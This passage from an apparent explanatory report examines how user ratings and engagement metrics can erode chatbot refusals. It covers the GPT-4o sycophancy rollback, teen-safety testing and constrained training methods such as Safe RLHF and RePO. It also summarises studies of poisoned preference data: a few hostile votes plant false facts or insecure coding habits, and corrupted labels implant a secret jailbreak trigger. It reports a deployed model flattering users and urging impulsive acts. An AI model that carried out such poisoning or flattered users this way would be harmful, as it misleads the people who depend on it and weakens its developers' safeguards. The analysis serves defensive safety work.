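The paper's most successful method first trained a model on part of the data and used it to predict the labels of the rest. It then removed all users whose labels disagreed with the predictions too often, and removed only the disagreeing labels from the remaining users. The table gives the classifier's error rate on correctly labelled messages. Without any trolls, the rate was 4%.

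| Type of troll | No defence | With the method | If all bad labels were known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses 80% of labels on ordinary messages | 31% | 12% | 8% |
| Reverses 80% of labels on hard messages | 29% | 11% | 5% |
| Calls everything safe | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| Calls everything unsafe | 22% | 10% | 5% |
| Labels carelessly | 16% | 8% | 6% |
| Sends only disguised unsafe messages and calls them safe | 21% | 28% | 5% |

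The method worked when half the users were hostile because most labels were still correct. In the first row, these users reversed 80% of their labels, so 40% of all labels were wrong.

The last row is the closest match to harmful requests. Its trolls sent unsafe messages without obvious warning signs, such as swearing, and always labelled them safe. The helpful users sent only ordinary messages, so nobody labelled the trolls' messages correctly. No method did better than having no defence, and most increased the error rate. Removing all of a suspect user's data raised it to 38%, presumably because this excluded people whose labels disagreed with a misled model.

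Ju and colleagues also tried the approach on 527 messages from BlenderBot 3's public website. Looking at all of a person's messages helped identify the low-quality ones. The test did not examine whether people's ratings were honest.

### When most raters want the answer

Some newer methods reverse hostile ratings instead of discarding them. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, extend the Bradley–Terry model by giving each rater k a trust value α. The probability that the rater prefers response *a* to response *b* becomes

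σ(α_k [r(a) − r(b)])

A positive α means the rater tends to agree with the learned reward, an α of zero means their choices are uninformative, and a negative α means they consistently prefer the opposite. A rater who always picks the worse option is therefore as useful as one who always picks the better one.

Reversing the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the raters' choices alone can't show which group is right. The method therefore relies on reliable raters outnumbering hostile ones. When they did, it identified the right group in about 99% of artificial tests. The researchers also used the method to train simulated robots, but not chatbots.

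Suppose a developer applied this method to requests for help with reading a partner's messages, where 80% of senders want the steps and 20% want a refusal. It would treat the 20% as hostile and reverse their votes, so all the ratings would favour the steps. In the earlier calculation with β = 0.1, this would lower the chatbot's final refusal rate from about 20% to 0.4%.

Judging each person by all their ratings wouldn't solve this, because most people who want to spy on a partner would still look like reliable raters.

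Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that when people rate answers to their own prompts, the same trait can affect both what they ask and which answers they like. Doctors, for example, ask more specialised medical questions and also prefer more technical answers. The ratings then don't show what other people would think of those answers. For the spying request, the missing ratings are those of people who would never send it, and a consistency check can't recover them from the senders' ratings.

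### How few hostile votes can matter

Someone could also rate answers dishonestly to change a chatbot for everyone. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single user with no special access could do this through prompts and votes if the developer trained on the votes without screening them. With 200 hostile votes among 2,000, a small model endorsed invented facts in 51% to 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%.

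The number of hostile votes mattered more than their share. In a test with false financial news, training on 100 hostile votes mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false version from 34% to 73%. The researchers suggest that the hostile votes were barely offset because the ordinary votes were about other subjects. This resembles the 2% result, where the majority's ratings also applied to different conversations.

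The attack was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. Moderate numbers of hostile votes had no effect on whether these answers contained invented facts or false news. In a preliminary test where half of 10,000 votes were hostile, the false content appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure programming habits were much easier to instill and appeared in 60% of the model's solutions. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to teach it a new fact. They didn't test refusal, but safety-trained models can usually still produce the answers they withhold, so refusal might be closer to the programming case.

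Results from studies of reward models are more mixed. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) reports that corrupting as little as 0.5% of annotators' labels could spoil a reward model. The damage carried over to a chatbot trained with that reward model only when far more labels were corrupted, probably an impractical number. The attack was ambitious, aiming to create a secret phrase that would unlock harmful answers to any request. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites theoretical work that also found that misleading this kind of training may take many false preferences.

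An attacker who can choose which labels to change needs to change fewer of them. *SAFER* (2025) reversed up to 5% of the labels in a preference dataset, choosing those most relevant to safety. The reward models became clearly worse at judging safety, but their scores on ordinary chat stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only ordinary chat would have missed the damage. Ordinary users can't choose which labels to change, but their complaints can affect the same kinds of examples without anyone planning it, as complaints about correct refusals did in Peng and colleagues' data.

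## Company metrics and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. Training on users' ratings was probably part of the cause. OpenAI didn't report that the update answered more malicious requests. The case matters for refusal mainly because OpenAI released the update after giving more weight to its popularity with users in a small trial than to the doubts of its expert testers. A company that chooses between versions this way could end up with a model that refuses fewer harmful requests, even if it never trained on users' reactions.

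### How the update went wrong

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which it chooses by asking whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec (its public rules for model behavior), and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how GPT-4o used memory, which carries information about a user between conversations, and included fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

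It isn't clear how new the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter explanation published earlier the same week, OpenAI describes these ratings as a regular part of how it teaches its models and blames the failure on too much attention to short-term feedback. The update may have used the same ratings in a new way or given them more weight. OpenAI gives no weights in either post, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed to the failure.

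Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately. The formula for reward training suggests how three small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose each change raises the reward for a flattering answer by 0.08 points relative to a plain one, with the drift penalty at β = 0.1. One change multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.8), or about 2.2. If 2% of answers were flattering before, about 4% are afterwards, an increase testers could easily miss. All three changes together multiply the odds by about 11, which raises the share to 18%. By the same arithmetic, if each change favoured compliance by 0.08 points, a chatbot that refused 99% of some kind of request would refuse 98% after one change and 90% after all three.

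OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. For example, it might have told a jealous user that he was right to suspect his partner of cheating. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

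### Why OpenAI's tests didn't stop it

OpenAI had several checks in place before the launch, and only one of them raised a doubt.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testers | How the model behaves in use | Some thought it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety tests that can block a launch | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | No failure reported |
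| A/B test | Thumbs, choices between two answers, and usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, but the company hadn't asked its testers to look for it, and some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose whether to act on the good metrics or on the testers' vague unease. It launched the model because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called this the wrong decision.

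The A/B test may have worked as designed. People in the trial apparently liked the model, at least in the short term, but the test wasn't detailed enough to show that they liked it partly for its flattery. More ratings of the same kind might not have helped.

User feedback also seems to have helped OpenAI notice the mistake. Over the weekend after the launch, the company watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong. OpenAI doesn't explain which kinds of feedback were decisive. Flattery can annoy the person who receives it, so some of the hundreds of millions of users are bound to complain, whereas people who get help with a harmful request have less reason to.

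OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, and to act on testers' doubts even when an A/B test looked good. It also planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should help more with flattery than with harmful requests.

### What the case shows about refusal

The GPT-4o update doesn't prove that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings destroys safety training. OpenAI published no refusal rates for the update or for the version it replaced, so we don't know whether refusals fell, rose or stayed the same. A large drop in refusals of plainly malicious requests would probably have shown up in the safety tests, which could have stopped the launch, but a small drop, or one confined to disguised requests, might not have.

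OpenAI had launch-blocking tests for harmful requests but none for sycophancy, and it released a sycophantic update. The tests may be why refusal didn't visibly fail. It's also possible that the safety signal was stronger than the signal against flattery, or that GPT-4o refused so consistently that training had few compliant answers to reinforce. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have to train a model on the same mix of rewards and compare its refusals before and after training, including in versions that failed the tests.

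The two behaviours are also less distinct than the tests implied. When someone describes a plan to confront an ex-partner at work and asks for encouragement rather than instructions, a good answer still withholds what the user wants, much as a refusal does. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, training on ratings removed this kind of restraint. OpenAI did test answers to questions about suicide and health before launch, but it acknowledged afterwards that deeply personal advice hadn't been a primary focus and said such advice would become a larger part of its safety work.

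### How metrics can weaken refusal without training

A company can select against refusal by releasing the version that users prefer. The versions might differ because of their training data, their safety filters or chance. Choosing between them this way favours whatever users rate highly, even if none of them was trained on ratings. Meta can use predicted heart reactions to make the same kind of choice before a live test begins.

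A test comparing two versions of ChatGPT could detect how even a small difference in refusal rates affects engagement. Suppose the versions are identical except that A refuses in 3% of conversations and B in 1%. If a refusal lowers the chance of another message by 10 percentage points, which is within the range Kireyev found, the share of conversations that continue will be 0.2 percentage points higher for B. If about a quarter of conversations continue, the company needs roughly 740,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. ChatGPT could collect that many from a tiny fraction of its users.

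Now suppose that the versions differ only on requests for help with spying on a partner, which make up one conversation in 10,000, and that A always refuses while B always complies. B's advantage is then 0.001 percentage points, and the company would need about 29 billion conversations per version to detect it. An A/B test therefore puts almost no direct pressure on how a chatbot handles rare and serious requests, but its results also wouldn't show if the chatbot stopped refusing them.

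The greater danger is that refusals of harmless and harmful requests may rise and fall together, as they did in the reward models Peng and colleagues trained. If candidate chatbots vary in the same way, a company that picks the least annoying one will often pick one slightly more willing to help with spying.

This effect can accumulate. Suppose a company chooses among five candidates at each launch, and their refusal rates on harmful requests are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 points and a correlation of −0.3 with popularity. Choosing the most popular candidate would lower the refusal rate by about 0.7 points on average. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year. If each new set of candidates centred on the previous winner, five such choices would lower a refusal rate of 99% to about 95.5%, so the chatbot would answer more than four times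 as many harmful requests. This could happen without anyone training the chatbot to comply, and no single launch would look like a serious mistake. These figures are invented, however, and the real correlation could be zero.

A launch-blocking test limits this decline. If every candidate model had to refuse at least 97% of the test prompts, the company could only choose the most popular of those that passed. OpenAI runs its A/B test after the safety checks, so users' preferences decide between models that have already passed. This protects refusal well for the requests the tests cover. A 97% threshold would still allow the refusal rate to fall from 99% to 97%, which would triple the number of harmful answers, and it would not protect refusal for kinds of request that nobody thought to test.

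Metrics also affect which problems a company works on. A team that has to increase weekly users can shorten the list of forbidden topics, loosen a filter, or spend its time reducing over-refusal instead of catching disguised harmful requests. Any of these could matter more than the choice between two finished models, and would be harder for outsiders to see.

### Commercial reasons to refuse less

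OpenAI was under strong commercial pressure in early December 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Fox Business' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman issues ‘code red’ to bolster ChatGPT’s quality* summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the memo. Altman wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable and more personal, and to answer a wider range of questions. He postponed work on advertising, a personal assistant and agents for health and shopping, and set up a daily call for the people responsible for improving the chatbot.

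OpenAI faced real competition from Google. Gemini had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, and a new version had just beaten OpenAI's models on industry benchmarks. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, but OpenAI wasn't profitable and depended on investors.

Answering "a wider range of questions" could mean refusing less, knowing more, or handling questions that the model had previously answered badly. The phrase is a newspaper's paraphrase and doesn't mention refusals or harmful requests, so the memo is evidence of pressure to increase use but only weak evidence of pressure to comply with dangerous requests. In *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says 'code red' will force the company to focus* (Nolan, 2025), OpenAI's chief operating officer described such alerts as a standard way for companies to concentrate on their priorities.

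OpenAI had already been open about wanting fewer refusals. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) notes that the company changed its moderation policies in February 2025 to prioritize "intellectual freedom", and later presented GPT-5 as refusing fewer queries. There are good reasons for this unrelated to market share. Most of the refusals in the Chatbot Arena data were responses to prompts that OpenAI's own moderation tool hadn't flagged. But when commercial and principled reasons both favor fewer refusals, a company may not check very carefully whether the ones it eliminates are unnecessary.

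Politics can add to the pressure. Dai and colleagues point out that OpenAI's change came shortly after a change of US administration. In July 2025, the Trump administration announced that the federal government would contract only for language models that were "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". This gives companies that want government contracts a reason to avoid refusals that look partisan. Chinese law creates a different pressure by requiring generated content to reflect "core socialist values". Neither rule is aimed at protecting third parties, such as the jealous user's partner.

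### Legal and commercial reasons to refuse more

People whom ratings leave out can object through lawsuits. An A/B test averages over millions of conversations, so one disastrous conversation barely changes the result. A court case can be about that single conversation, and the plaintiff may be a relative who never used the chatbot. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI was facing a string of lawsuits over harm to young people, including deaths, when it launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026.

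This pressure was already visible during the code red. *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* (Curry, 2025) reports that OpenAI introduced stricter rules for users under 18 that same month, alongside its GPT-5.2 model. So the company was trying to make ChatGPT answer more questions in general while restricting what it told teenagers. These aims are compatible if the chatbot can identify teenagers, which has proved difficult.

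Liability is a crude signal of what to refuse, though. People rarely sue over a refusal, so a company that thought only about lawsuits would refuse far too much. The cases that reach court or the newspapers also concern particular harms, such as suicide, so a company may become very careful about those while paying little attention to others, such as covert monitoring of a partner.

Business customers exert a different kind of pressure because the buyer often isn't the user. An employer has little reason to want a chatbot that helps staff with fraud, even if the staff would rate it highly. Nolan attributes Anthropic's popularity with businesses to its coding tools and its reputation for AI safety. It is hard to know how much the reputation contributed, since a company might buy the best coding tool regardless of what it refuses to do. Businesses also dislike refusals that interrupt legitimate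 work, so they probably reward a chatbot for refusing accurately more than for refusing often.

A company that sells ads earns more when people spend longer in the product, so advertising makes engagement more valuable. But advertisers may not want their brands next to a conversation about weapons. OpenAI delayed advertising in December 2025 to concentrate on the product, so that decision is not evidence of which effect is stronger.

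OpenAI's stated aims don't settle how it weighs these pressures. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published on 29 October 2026, organises the company's rules around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. Those two conflict whenever a user clearly intends harm. The rules describe how models should behave, but a company can sincerely hold them while its launch process favours something else. This happened with the April 2025 update, which OpenAI launched even though its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy.

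### What held and what failed in ChatGPT for Teens

An outside test in 2026 found a pattern similar to the GPT-4o case, in which a firm refusal remained while other protections were weaker. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, its launch announcement of 18 August, OpenAI promised stronger safeguards, features to promote healthy use and more control for parents. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates technology for families, then tested the product through its research institute, the Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, dated 7 October, rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

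The institute had run a full set of tests on ChatGPT in July and early August. After the launch it repeated the prompts on the same kinds of accounts, using more than 4,000 prompts altogether. This is better than a single round of testing, but there was no comparison group. If OpenAI changed the underlying model in the same period, anyone comparing the two rounds would have attributed the effect to the new teen features.

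ChatGPT continued to refuse explicit sexual role-play but did much worse in other areas. It failed to refer users to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where testers thought it should have, and it fell below the institute's 95% threshold on three of five severe harms. Parents of more than a dozen newly linked accounts would have received no alerts about conversations on suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. The institute also reports that some protections got worse after the launch.

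*Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of TechCrunch's reporting, reports that testers found the teen version had largely dropped the follow-up questions that chatbots use to keep a conversation going. But it still used other language that invited users to stay, and the testers found such cues "pervasive even in crisis situations". OpenAI disputed the findings and said that the testing didn't reflect how its teen safeguards work.

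OpenAI's objection is plausible for the parental alerts. The institute received alerts only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and concluded that the system depends on accumulated history. A real teenager's account may have plenty of history that a new test account lacks. The objection seems less convincing for missed referrals, because a chatbot should be able to recommend a crisis line without knowing about the user's earlier conversations.

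The refusal may have held while the cues to keep talking persisted because sexual role-play is much easier to define in a rule. OpenAI's rules for under-18s forbid it in the first person even if it isn't graphic, so the company can test for it and block it with a classifier. An invitation to keep talking is harmless in most conversations. It isn't always wrong even in a crisis, since a counsellor might also want a distressed person to stay on the line. The harm lies in offering more chat instead of help from a human, which is much harder to put into a rule. The cues don't prove that OpenAI trained the chatbot to prolong conversations, since a model could pick up the same habits from being trained to sound friendly.

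The institute describes ChatGPT for Teens as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, rather than a separate model. OpenAI turns these on for accounts it believes belong to teenagers. A company can therefore add refusals after training, whatever its reward signals have taught the model, but these refusals apply only when the company recognises the user as a teenager. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version over many days, even when the testers told the chatbot they were 13 and it acknowledged this.

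### Limits that override the user

Later that month, OpenAI restricted some answers knowing that many affected users would have innocent reasons for asking. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists the announcement, *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, under 30 October 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and the attackers, even if the detail is available elsewhere online. It won't reconstruct an attack, explain how the attacker obtained weapons or compare in detail how much harm different attacks did. Users can still ask about warning signs and the effects on victims. The limits apply "regardless of a user’s age or reason for asking".

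Teenagers face a further restriction on practical information about weapons and security systems. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that the restriction comes amid growing scrutiny of the risks to young users and of AI companies' role in detecting threats. OpenAI also said publicly that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year.

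A student writing about a historical attack will sometimes get a worse answer under these rules, and would be right to give it a thumbs down. Some of these answers will be over-refusals by the definition used for other studies, but OpenAI has deliberately chosen to accept them, unlike the refusal to explain how to kill a frozen program.

ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation when someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously hurting another person, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such endings. This conflicts directly with engagement, because users can't send more messages in an ended chat or return to a paused account. Ending the chat also removes the perverse reward for refusals that provoke retries, because the user can't keep trying in the same conversation. OpenAI may expect to benefit from fewer lawsuits or a better reputation. If so, its incentive is still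 commercial, but it doesn't come from the reactions of the person making the request.

### How refusal rates have changed

If engagement metrics were steadily weakening refusals, we might expect deployed chatbots' refusal rates to fall over time. The best public monitoring so far shows rates both rising and falling. Dai and colleagues collected 3,121 Wikipedia passages on 421 social and political topics and regularly asked several models to repeat them during 2025. Each model refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of the requests. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had announced.

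Some refusals became more common without any announcement. GPT-4.1 refused substantially more text about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began to refuse material on medication abortion in early September. Around that time, Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who distribute abortion medication by mail. Dai and colleagues can't see what OpenAI changed, so they treat the timing as a reason to investigate further. The 52 categories also average only about 60 passages each, so one extra refusal moves a typical category's rate by nearly 2 percentage points.

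Changes like these, and the fall in toxic responses in the WildChat logs in June 2023, look more like the result of particular decisions than of a slow drift caused by user feedback, though neither record rules out drift. Wikipedia articles are neutral reference text, so nearly every refusal to repeat one is presumably unnecessary. GPT-5's lower rate of these refusals therefore suggests less over-refusal, but it doesn't show whether the model helps people spy on their partners.

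Detecting drift would require testing every version of a chatbot with the same set of harmful and harmless prompts, including disguised requests that its developer hadn't used for testing. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to describe the known limitations of even its smaller releases. Publishing the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts with each release, along with the A/B results that favoured it, would show whether following users' preferences was making the chatbot stop refusing requests it should refuse.

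## Tests of other ways to collect or combine feedback

Researchers have tried to improve training on feedback by delaying the rating, asking people other than the user, limiting how harmful an answer may be, and making refusals less frustrating. Several of these methods did well in tests. But when they teach a chatbot to refuse requests that would hurt someone else, the chatbot learns this from safety labels, written rules or uninvolved judges, not from engagement.

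### Ratings given after the consequences

People who rate advice as soon as they get it have to guess how it will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests showing raters the consequences first. In the main experiment, a simulated customer asks a chatbot about three products and buys one or none. A language model then predicts what happens next, for example that the new television lacks the resolution the customer needed. The simulated customer rates the chatbot only after seeing this outcome. Overselling the television no longer raises the rating, because the predicted outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about it.

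The researchers then had each of 200 people shop with one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on these hindsight ratings. An unsuitable purchase scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
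| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared the two chatbots by immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between them.

Liang and colleagues didn't test harmful requests, but their study is relevant to refusal in two ways. First, buying nothing is better than buying the wrong thing, so a chatbot can get a good hindsight rating by giving customers an answer they didn't want to hear. Second, although the training covered only shopping, it changed how often the model declined to answer in a separate privacy test. The original model declined 62% of the time, the model trained on immediate ratings 58%, and the model trained on hindsight ratings 71%. This is a hint that honesty learned in harmless conversations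 can carry over to refusals, but it comes from one small model.

Hindsight could plausibly help people who ask for something that would hurt them. Suppose a user wants a dangerous fasting plan and, before seeing any consequences, would rate the plan 0.8 and a refusal 0.3. With the drift penalty at β = 0.1, training on those ratings would lower the chatbot's refusal rate from 99% to about 40%. If the user first saw a simulation in which the plan put them in hospital, they might rate the plan 0.2, and training would favour refusing.

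Collecting ratings in hindsight could make the chatbot refuse the jealous user less often. He might rate the monitoring instructions 0.8 at first and 0.9 after learning that they worked and his partner never noticed. If he rates a refusal 0.3 both times, the chatbot's final refusal rate falls from about 40% to about 20%. The method measures value by the user's own preferences, so the partner's distress counts only if the user cares about it. *Aligned with Whom* (2022) distinguishes direct alignment, which serves the goals of whoever operates a system, from social alignment, which also counts the effects on everyone else. It adds that most people are somewhat altruistic. A simulation that showed the partner's distress might therefore change some users' ratings, though the users most determined to hurt someone are the least likely to change theirs.

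A company could also ask real users for a second rating a week later, which would still be an engagement-derived signal. But users seriously injured by an answer would be among the least likely to reply. Simulation avoids that problem because a language model, rather than the user, supplies the warning about what dangerous fasting does.

### Raters who didn't send the request

Developers can ask people who have nothing to gain from an answer to judge it. For *CAREBench* (2026), a set of child-safety tests, parents compared 802 pairs of responses to 201 prompts. Their instructions were to judge whether the response, rather than the prompt, was acceptable from a parent's perspective. Specialists reviewed some responses about mental illness and about using a chatbot as a therapist. Parents have an interest in a teenager's safety that the teenager's own thumbs up may not reflect, but they may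 also want to block questions that a teenager has good reason to ask.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a broader test in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had written and ranked four possible responses to each. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

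This kind of feedback can reveal protections missing from written rules. In one conversation, a researcher reading the participants' comments inferred that they wanted the chatbot to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which an automated analysis of the same data had overlooked. But the participants judged single answers without weighing wider effects. OpenAI gives the example of erotica, which people ranked without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot. Having someone other than the requester judge the answers therefore doesn't guarantee that third parties will be considered. OpenAI made the final decisions, adopting some of the changes the data suggested and rejecting or postponing others.

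Another approach is to have the public write the rules. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unusable entries, leaving 275 statements, then kept those with support across different groups of voters.

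The researchers grouped people who voted alike, which produced two groups. They then scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups expected to agree with it. If 95% of one group and 40% of the other supported a statement, it scored 0.38, well below the cut-off of about 0.72. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises the concern that the process still amounts to majority rule. Multiplying the shares reduces that risk for a minority large enough to form its own group, but not for people scattered across both groups or missing from the sample.

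The researchers reworded the winning statements as instructions, such as one to choose the most respectful response. A language model used these instructions to judge a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers trained a second chatbot in the same way on the rules Anthropic had written for Claude. The two performed about equally well in language, mathematics and helpfulness, but the one trained on the public's statements showed less social bias in all nine categories tested.

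Anthropic's rules scored 22 points on harmlessness and the public's scored 0, a gap that corresponds to winning about 53% of direct comparisons. The difference was barely significant, and the paper elsewhere labels the same scores "harmfulness", which would reverse the result. The safest conclusion is that the two sets of rules led to similar behaviour.

The chatbots refused in different ways. When asked whether to legalise murder, the public's chatbot was more likely to argue against it, while the other was more likely to decline to discuss it. The public's chatbot also explained why the moon landing was real, while the other refused to answer. Public rules can therefore reduce over-refusal as well as guide refusal. However, Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. The jealous user's request creates such a conflict, because one principle calls for helping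 him and another for preventing harm.

### A weighted sum or a limit

Developers have to combine judgments about harm with users' ratings, however they collect those judgments. The simplest method is to subtract a multiple of the harm score from the user's score. The table applies this method to the jealous user's request, with invented harm scores from 0 to 1. The last column shows an alternative that rules out any response with a harm score above 0.3, however highly users rate it.

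| Response | Users' score | Harm | Sum, harm weighted 0.2 | Sum, harm weighted 1 | Sum, harm weighted 2 | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps for a hidden monitoring app | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.60 | −0.20 | −1.20 | No |
| General remarks on such apps and the law | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Yes |
| A refusal that offers help with a conversation | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Yes |

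With a weight of 0.2, the harmful steps score highest. With a weight of 2, the refusal scores higher than general remarks that the developer considers acceptable. A weight of 1 gives the right result here, but if users' score for the steps rose from 0.8 to 1.5, the steps would again come out ahead, 0.5 to 0.4. The limit would still exclude them, leaving the general remarks with the highest score.

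The standard version of this idea comes from Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*. They asked crowdworkers to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. For a question about how to become a serial killer, for instance, a worker could mark the full answer as more helpful and the refusal as less harmful. The workers agreed with one another more often this way (69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety) than when they gave a single overall preference (62%). The researchers trained one model to predict helpfulness, r, and another to predict harm, c, which is positive for a harmful response and negative for a harmless one. Ideally, training would

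maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and response y

It is hard to guarantee this for every possible response, so they limited the average instead:

E[c(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

where d sets how strict the limit is. In practice, training still uses a sum, r − λc, but λ rises when average harm is above the limit and falls when it is below. The developer chooses the acceptable level of harm, and the weight adjusts to reach it.

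After three rounds of training, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of the chatbot's answers harmful, down from 53.08%, and its answers also became more helpful. The researchers also tried seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, for balancing helpfulness against harmlessness. The lowest and highest weights improved one at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable weight. Some of the improvement over the three rounds came from new training prompts, which the researchers found by trying to provoke harmful answers from each version of the chatbot.

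*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a flaw in limiting the average harm score, which it calls "safety compensation". Suppose a recipe has a harm score of −10 and instructions for spying on a partner have a score of +5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies the limit because the recipe's low score offsets the spying instructions' high one. The paper's method, RePO, replaces every negative score with zero before averaging. The average is then 2.5, and the chatbot can't offset harm to one person by being especially harmless to another.

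| Starting model | Safe answers before | With an average limit | With RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 44% | 91% | 96% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42% | 77% | 91% |

These figures come from the same harm model that guided the training, so they probably overstate how safe the answers are. On a largely different set of prompts, GPT-4 rated 72% of the RePO-trained Alpaca's answers safe, compared with 51% for the model trained with an average limit. That still left 28% of the RePO-trained model's answers that GPT-4 did not rate safe.

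Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a safety test after training. They set aside some prompts, train the chatbot to a stricter harm limit than required, and then use the set-aside prompts to calculate how high its average harm could plausibly be. If that upper bound exceeds the required limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a chatbot. Suppose the limit is 0, the average harm is −0.04 and the standard deviation is 1. The 95% upper bound is about +0.01 with 1,000 test prompts, so the chatbot fails, but about −0.01 with 4,000, so it passes.

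The guarantee covers only average harm, as the harm model measures it, on prompts like those in the test. If that model fails to flag spying instructions disguised as a scene from a novel, the test will miss them too. The researchers tested the method on models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, far smaller than leading chatbots.

Other methods change how developers enforce the limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable weight with a fixed penalty for exceeding the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates a response. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) handles several limits at once, such as limits on toxicity, deception and privacy violations. It collects people's feedback on slightly altered versions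 of the chatbot, so the researchers also have to keep those versions safe.

That method needs people to say whether an answer is safe, as well as which of two answers they prefer. A comparison can show that one set of spying instructions is less harmful than another without showing that either is acceptable. Users' thumbs ratings and heart reactions don't show whether an answer is acceptable either.

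A developer could take r from hearts or thumbs and c from trained annotators. The experiments with Safe RLHF and RePO didn't use ratings from people who wanted the answers for themselves, so this combination remains largely untested. Meta used a weighted sum rather than a limit when it trained on hearts. A limit set at the original rate of unsafe responses would have rejected both heart-trained versions because their rates were slightly higher, though the differences could have been due to chance.

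A limit can also protect particular people. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* shows how to maximise total welfare while capping the loss to any individual or group. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 users' requests for help spying on their partners, and each user gains 3 while each partner loses 2. Total welfare rises by 100, so a developer who maximised the total would have the chatbot answer. A rule that nobody may lose more than 1 would forbid it. But to apply that rule, the developer has to know how much the partners lose, and users' ratings don't contain that information.

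### Refusals that frustrate users less

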